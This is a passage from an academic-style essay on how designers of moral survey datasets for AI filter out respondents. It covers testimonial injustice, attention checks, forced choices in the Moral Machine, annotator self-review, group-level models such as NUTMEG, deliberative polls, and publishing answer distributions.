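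Other designers want to report what a public thinks, so for them removing a sincere view is an error whatever its merit. A survey of how many people believe that vaccines cause autism would be useless if researchers removed everyone who got the answer wrong. Similarly, if 30% of a population think an act is wrong and the filtered data give 22%, the report is off by 8 percentage points, even if the act is morally fine and the missing people all reasoned badly. All three steps of the designers' argument could be true without making the report any more accurate.

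Some designers want to know what the public would think if it were better informed, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do in their work on kidneys. This aim is reasonable, but it requires a prediction about everyone, including people who currently fail the test. The answers of those who pass are a good basis for that prediction only if the others would reach similar views once informed. As a useful safeguard, Brennan's plan for enlightened preference voting calls for publishing the raw votes so that outsiders can check the calculation. Survey designers could likewise publish the public's actual answers next to their estimate of its informed ones.

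Designers cause confusion when they filter data for one purpose and describe the data as if they had been filtered for another. Those who passed the screen in the chatbot exercise may have been the right people to write the rules, but that does not make them representative of Americans who had never read about AI.

### Whether an automated rule can wrong a respondent

A filter might also treat respondents unjustly, apart from any damage it does to the data. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) describes the wrong a speaker suffers when a hearer gives them too little credibility because of prejudice. Her main example is Tom Robinson in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man on trial in Alabama in 1935. He tells the truth, and the evidence shows he could not have caused the victim's injuries, but the white jury disbelieves him.

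Fricker calls an injustice like this systematic, because racial prejudice affects Robinson in many other parts of life. She calls an injustice incidental if the prejudice has only local effects. For example, the referees of a scientific journal might dogmatically dislike a research method and distrust anyone who uses it.

People who answer a survey are testifying about their own opinions. A designer who discards a careful answer as careless gives the respondent too little credibility on a subject they know better than anyone else. This is true whether or not the opinion is morally correct, so Fricker's idea applies most clearly to surveys meant to report what people think.

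However, an automated rule has no prejudices of its own, and Fricker does not count innocent mistakes as testimonial injustice. She imagines a philosopher who looks up a fellow academic, finds him listed under medical sciences and takes him for a doctor. Not knowing that he is an ethicist, the philosopher gives too little weight to his opinion about ethics. Fricker does not consider this a testimonial injustice, even if the mistake came from a careless web search. An attention check that wrongly fails a careful reader is a similar case, as are the open-mindedness items about "beliefs", as long as their authors had not noticed the problem.

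On Fricker's definition, using a filter is a testimonial injustice only if prejudice influenced the people who wrote, chose or kept it. A designer who chose a reflection test because they thought religious people could not think for themselves would commit this injustice. A designer who dismissed every argument from scripture as thoughtless would resemble the journal referees, although the injustice could be systematic in a country where believers face prejudice in other areas too. Designers who keep a test after an audit has shown that it rejects careful believers can no longer call its errors innocent. But they may be keeping it to save money or time rather than out of prejudice, and in that case Fricker's term does not apply.

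In *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?*, Pozzi (2023) applies the idea to software. Pozzi describes Kathryn, a woman in acute pain who could not get medication because an automated system had given her a high risk score for opioid misuse. Pozzi argues that machine-learning systems like this can harm patients as "knowing subjects" and keep them from taking a meaningful part in decisions about their care. A survey respondent usually has much less to lose than Kathryn did, but in both cases people may trust a score more than the person's own account without asking whether that trust is justified.

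The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's account fits automated filters better than Fricker's. Christman (2012) explains in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, “Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions”* that Anderson thinks groups can unfairly lose credibility without any individual being at fault, because they have unequal access to the markers of credibility. A good score on a survey's quality checks is one such marker, and people with more schooling or a better command of the survey's language can often score well more easily. The same groups lose credibility in survey after survey, even though each designer who uses such a score may be acting reasonably.

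Anderson argues that institutions have to correct problems like this, because individuals who try to be fairer may not notice them. For moral datasets, a journal or professional body could require designers to publish pass rates by group. Christman agrees with Anderson but adds that such rules work badly if the people who must follow them do not share the values behind them. Designers who saw the requirement as paperwork could publish the pass rates without changing the filter.

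## Removing noise while keeping dissent

Designers can often reduce noise without removing people. The easiest way is to improve the survey so that fewer careful respondents look careless. Designers can also ask people to explain their answers, estimate a separate answer for each group, or give everyone more information. These methods keep more people in the data than a strict filter would, but some methods can still lose or change those people's views.

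### Improving the survey

Shortening a text can raise pass rates, as the German survey showed, but the gaps between education groups may remain. If designers cut a relevant detail from a dilemma, such as whether a patient consented, respondents will make their own assumptions, and two people who seem to disagree may be judging different cases.

Some researchers try to make inattentive people pay attention. *Can we turn shirkers into workers?* (2016) describes this as an alternative to either dropping or keeping them. Warnings have had discouraging results. *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding* compared 812 people who saw an active warning, a passive one or none in a survey with six attention checks. Of those who saw an active warning, 62.9% passed every check, compared with 52.0% for a passive warning and 55.0% for none, but the number of failed checks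 did not differ significantly between groups. In the large US election survey where a tenth of respondents contradicted themselves, pointing out inconsistent answers did not make people more attentive afterwards.

Pressure to be careful could also change people's answers. Clifford and Jerit (2015) tested several prompts, including one that asked people to commit to reading carefully, and worded one warning to reduce any pressure to give socially desirable answers. Someone with an unpopular religious view might hide it from a researcher who seems to be checking up on them. Designers who use warnings should therefore compare warned and unwarned people's moral answers as well as their pass rates.

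Another option is to let people retry a failed check. *Examining Emailed Feedback as Boosters After a College Drinking Intervention* describes a planned trial in which US students who fail a check are told their answer is wrong and must correct it before continuing. The plan gives no evidence that this improves the rest of their answers, but a second attempt could keep more careful readers in the data. If they fail a check 5% of the time, only 0.25% will fail twice. A second attempt also raises the chance that someone clicking at random among five options will pass, from 20% to 36%. Designers need to limit the number of attempts, since anyone can pass eventually. A second attempt also does little for people who misread the item both times.

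Misreading is a particular risk with translated checks. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* used two attention checks. Of the people who reached them, 4% failed one and 24% failed the other. People in Brazil, India and Türkiye often failed, while those in Romania, Uruguay and the United Kingdom failed much less often. The researchers concluded the checks had evened out data quality between countries, but a poorly translated item could also produce these gaps. Before using a translated check, designers can ask a few native speakers to restate it in their own words. They have to do this for every language, and a small test will find only the worst problems.

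The best evidence that a redesign can even out pass rates comes from the open-mindedness scale. When researchers replaced "beliefs" with "opinions", the correlation between scores and religious belief fell by about half. Designers can test two wordings on random halves of a pilot sample with little effort, but they still have to decide whether the new wording measures the same trait.

### Letting people reject the choice

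Moral surveys often force people to choose between two options. The Moral Machine, a website with millions of users, asked whom a self-driving car should kill if it cannot save everyone. Its results suggested that people wanted cars to favour some kinds of people over others. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain similar questions. About half had to choose which group to save, while the rest could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. Of those who could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. The forced choice had made it look as if most people wanted cars to discriminate by sex.

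The size of this effect depends partly on wording. In their response, *Reply to*, the Moral Machine's creators Awad, Dsouza and colleagues point out that the first two options mentioned killing and the equal option did not. In a second study, Bigman and Gray reworded the equal option to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than before on half of the questions. It was still 92.6% for gender, but 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it.

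Awad and colleagues also had data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who set sliders to show how much each trait should matter. The middle position, which meant equal treatment, was the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status. Most users still favoured the young over the old. The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's earlier choices, which may have discouraged some people from moving them to the middle.

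An option to reject the choice should sound no more pleasant than the others and have a clear meaning. Paulo and Bigman argue that people can understand "equal" treatment in different ways, and propose asking about impartiality instead. The option should also be separate from "I can't decide". *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) found hedging, self-correction and discomfort with choosing in interviews about such decisions, which suggests that people can feel undecided and report it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* also tried an option worded "I need more information". If a survey combines all of these into one option, researchers can't tell a pacifist's refusal from indifference.

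Adding compromises is riskier because a compromise can hide dissent, since people on opposite sides may both accept it. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 dilemmas, a compromise and one that changed the terms of the conflict. People chose one of the new options about 60% of the time, but random choice would have produced 50%, so this is weaker evidence of demand than it seems.

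A survey with better options can still exclude people through its attention checks. Bigman and Gray removed 647 of the 2,999 people in their main study for failing at least one of three such checks. One required them to set a slider to a number greater than 15 and divisible by 10, which tests arithmetic as well as attention.

### Asking people for their reasons

Designers who still cannot tell whether an unusual answer is a mistake can ask the person who gave it. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, did this for a language task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, for a total of 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people made 7,732 judgments about whether each explanation, including their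 own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error only if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation for it. In one example, a text said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. One annotator thought this contradicted the statement that they can cost as much as $5. Two other annotators later accepted that explanation, but its writer did not, so the label counted as an error.

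Annotators accepted 88.6% of their own explanations. The method removed 129 errors from the 878 different labels they had given to the 500 pairs. The remaining 749 labels averaged 1.5 per pair, so many pairs still had more than one valid answer.

The result would have been different if the other annotators had decided what to remove. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how many other annotators approved of them. The people who had given the 100 lowest-ranked labels judged 47 of them to be errors. At least one person who had given each of the other 53 still stood by it. A filter that removed those 100 would have deleted more sincere answers than mistakes.

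In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data with two definitions of error. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of error were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for other pairs. When they used each annotator's later view of their own answer, the odds for ambiguous pairs were only 0.68 times those for other pairs. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because they identified ambiguous pairs from the annotations. Still, the contrast suggests that judging answers against the consensus can misclassify reasonable disagreement as carelessness.

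Chew and colleagues also propose a way to check whether a task has a single shared answer. They model each judgment of someone else's answer as

log odds of accepting the answer = baseline + item effect + writer effect + judge effect + effect of this writer–judge pair

If most of the variation comes from the items, some questions are just harder than others, and a single answer to each is plausible. If certain pairs of people keep accepting each other's reasoning, the sample probably contains different points of view.

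Asking for reasons takes a lot of time. Each VariErr annotator spent about 26 hours writing explanations and 15 hours judging them, or nearly five minutes per pair of sentences. At that rate, a respondent would need more than an hour and a half for 20 dilemmas. The annotators were graduate students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers. Members of the public may find it harder to explain themselves, and many people who condemned the brother and sister in Haidt's story could not say why. Designers should therefore ask whether respondents still stand by their answer, without grading the explanation.

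Reading other people's reasons may also change someone's mind, and the procedure would then record that change as a corrected error. Designers can reduce this risk by having respondents review their own answers before they see anyone else's.

### Estimating one answer for each group

Many existing datasets contain no explanations, and their designers cannot contact the respondents again. If the dataset records each person's group, a statistical model can try to separate noise from disagreement between groups. Ivey and colleagues designed NUTMEG to do this. It resembles MACE, which assumes one true answer for everyone, but it allows each group its own. The model assumes that the data arose as follows:

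1. Each question has one true answer for each group. Before seeing any data, the model treats all possible answers as equally likely.
2. Each respondent has a fixed probability of answering a question properly. Otherwise the model counts the answer as spam.
3. A respondent who answers properly gives the true answer of their group.
4. A respondent who is spamming answers from a personal habit, such as usually clicking "yes".

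A computer then estimates each group's true answers together with the probabilities and habits that best explain the recorded answers. If most members of a religious minority say "wrong" when the majority says "acceptable", the model can treat both groups as competent.

In the simulation with 150 raters described earlier, NUTMEG estimated raters' competence better than MACE did, with a correlation of 0.81 against 0.58. NUTMEG recovered the majority's views about as well as the older methods did, and the minority's views much better. Its accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% as spam rose from zero to a quarter of the answers. It also overestimated how often the groups disagreed when disagreement was very rare, and underestimated it when disagreement was very common.

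Measuring a small group's views accurately takes many more answers per question. In another simulation, five answers per question were enough for 92% accuracy on the views of a group that made up 30% of the raters. For a group of 10%, even 15 answers were too few to reach that accuracy. If designers assign raters at random, a group of 10% will have nobody among the five raters on 59% of the questions (0.9⁵), and nobody among 15 raters on 21%. NUTMEG can fill such gaps by using questions where the other groups gave the same answers, but it is then guessing the minority's views from those of other groups. Designers can turn this feature off, or recruit more members of the small group.

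NUTMEG's central assumption is that all members of a group agree, though Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups vary more. In the invented survey, 140 members of group B call the act wrong and 60 do not. NUTMEG would probably give the group the single answer "wrong" and treat the other 60 answers as spam. Someone who disagrees with most of their own group on a quarter of yes/no questions would have a competence score of about 0.5 by the formula given earlier for MACE. Although NUTMEG protects a minority from the majority, it therefore treats dissenters within each group much as MACE treats the minority.

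Designers should not use these labels to report public opinion either. Group A's label would be "not wrong", so the survey would seem to show that 20% of the population calls the act wrong, when the true figure is 30%. Dividing B by how often people worship would make each subgroup more uniform but smaller. The 75 weekly worshippers make up 7.5% of the sample, so with 15 random raters per question, 31% of the questions would have no weekly worshipper among their raters.

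Tests with real data had mixed results. Ivey and colleagues trained language models to predict how people of different ages, races, genders and education levels would rate texts. NUTMEG's labels improved predictions for politeness, but for offensiveness no method did significantly better than the others. Ivey and colleagues think the groups did not differ systematically on offensiveness. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which moral values influenced such judgments more than people's region or culture did, so designers may be recording the wrong groups.

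Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found some comments on which raters disagreed within every possible group. They suspect that people who share a relevant viewpoint were missing from these small samples of raters. In two datasets with about 70 or more raters per comment, they could always find a group whose members did not split into opposing camps. This is weak evidence that real social groups explain the disagreement, because a few people in a large sample will nearly always agree by chance. If disagreement does not follow the recorded groups, a designer who runs NUTMEG could label it as spam even when it is sincere.

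### Informing people instead of excluding them

Designers can supply relevant facts that respondents lack. In a deliberative poll, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants then discuss the issue in small moderated groups, question experts and take the survey again. Nobody has to pass a knowledge test, so the answers of people who knew little at the start count as much as anyone else's.

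Some dissent should disappear in this process. If someone opposes organ donation only because of a false belief about how doctors treat donors, they may drop the objection once they learn the facts. But people may also change their answers to fit in. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had groups of liberals and groups of conservatives in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Members of each group also agreed more with one another, even in anonymous answers.

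Those groups were politically uniform and lacked the moderators and briefings of a deliberative poll. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin and colleagues examined small groups from 21 deliberative polls and found no routine or strong tendency for members to converge or become more extreme. The format therefore seems to matter, although Fishkin, who invented it, co-wrote the study.

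Organisers can also influence the result by choosing which facts to present. A briefing on assisted suicide could emphasise how patients suffer or how families pressure them, and every sentence in either version could be true. Organisers could ask people on each side to approve the briefing, or randomly assign participants to briefings written by opposing sides. If the two briefings produce different opinions, the organisers should not call either result "the informed view".

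Even a conversation that adds no facts can change people's minds. In the kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues, one participant said that a patient's working hours should not matter, but then used them as a sign of quality of life when comparing two patients. Designers should publish answers from before and after any discussion, so that readers can see which views became less common.

A cheaper approach is to estimate what people would think if they knew more. Scott Althaus did this for American public opinion in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). Such methods fit a model of this kind:

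log odds of holding a view = *a* + *b* × knowledge + *c* × traits + *d* × (knowledge × traits)

The researcher then gives everyone the highest knowledge score, leaves their other traits unchanged and averages the predictions. Althaus estimated that Americans would be more progressive on many social questions and more conservative about the size of government if they were better informed.

This method keeps everyone in the sample but replaces their answers with an estimate based on the group's well-informed members. Suppose 40 of the 200 members of group B score high on a knowledge test, and half of those 40 call the act wrong, compared with 75% of the other 160. The method estimates that 50% of the group would call the act wrong if informed, which erases the group's majority view without removing anyone. Because the estimate depends on only 40 people, its margin of error is about 15 points.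 It also has the same weakness as enlightened preference voting, since those 40 people may differ from the rest in more than knowledge. Of the two methods, deliberative polls are safer for dissenters, because people who learn the facts can still refuse to change their minds.

### Publishing the whole distribution

Designers can also stop reducing the answers to a single label. Instead of recording that an act is "wrong", a dataset could record that 70% of respondents called it wrong and 30% did not, with separate figures for each group. Xu and Jurgens found that research on annotator disagreement is moving towards systems that predict such distributions. If a system gives the answer "wrong" a probability *p*, its training can penalise it by

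loss = −0.7 × ln(*p*) − 0.3 × ln(1 − *p*)

The loss is lowest when *p* is 0.7, so the system learns how people are divided. If it trained only on the majority's label, it would learn to put *p* as close to 1 as possible.

This approach needs enough answers to each question. A view held by 10% of people will be missing from 59% of random samples of five, 12% of samples of 20 and 0.5% of samples of 50. A sample of 20 raters, which Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos consider sufficient for comparing groups, would still miss some uncommon views.

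Designers should also avoid combining answers to different questions. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos give a simulated example in which men and women disagree about which of two comments is toxic. Combining the ratings of both comments makes each gender seem divided within itself and hides the disagreement between them.

A full distribution of answers includes random clicks, which can make rare views look much more common than they are. Designers can reduce this problem by publishing one distribution for everyone and another that excludes people who failed a check. Someone also has to decide what an AI system should do when people split 70% to 30%. The developer may follow the majority, but publishing the distribution lets others see how many people disagreed and argue for a different rule.

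### The mildest remedy for each problem

| Problem | Mildest remedy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Careful people slip on a check | Allow a second attempt and record both | Lets through more random clickers |
| Many people miss an instruction in a long text | Shorten the text | May not narrow gaps between groups |
| One language group fails an item more often | Have native speakers restate it, then fix the translation | Finds only the worst problems |
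| A word makes a test harder for believers | Compare two wordings on random halves of a pilot | The new wording may measure something else |
| People reject both options or cannot decide | Add a separate, neutrally worded option for each | Reveals less about how people make trade-offs |
| An unusual answer might be a mistake | Ask the respondent to review it later | Takes time, and some people will not return |
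| Groups disagree in data that also contain spam | Estimate one answer per group | Treats dissent within a group as spam |
| People disagree in ways no recorded group explains | Publish the distribution for each question | Needs many answers and includes some noise |
| Respondents lack relevant facts | Inform everyone and publish answers from before and after | The choice of facts can favour one side |
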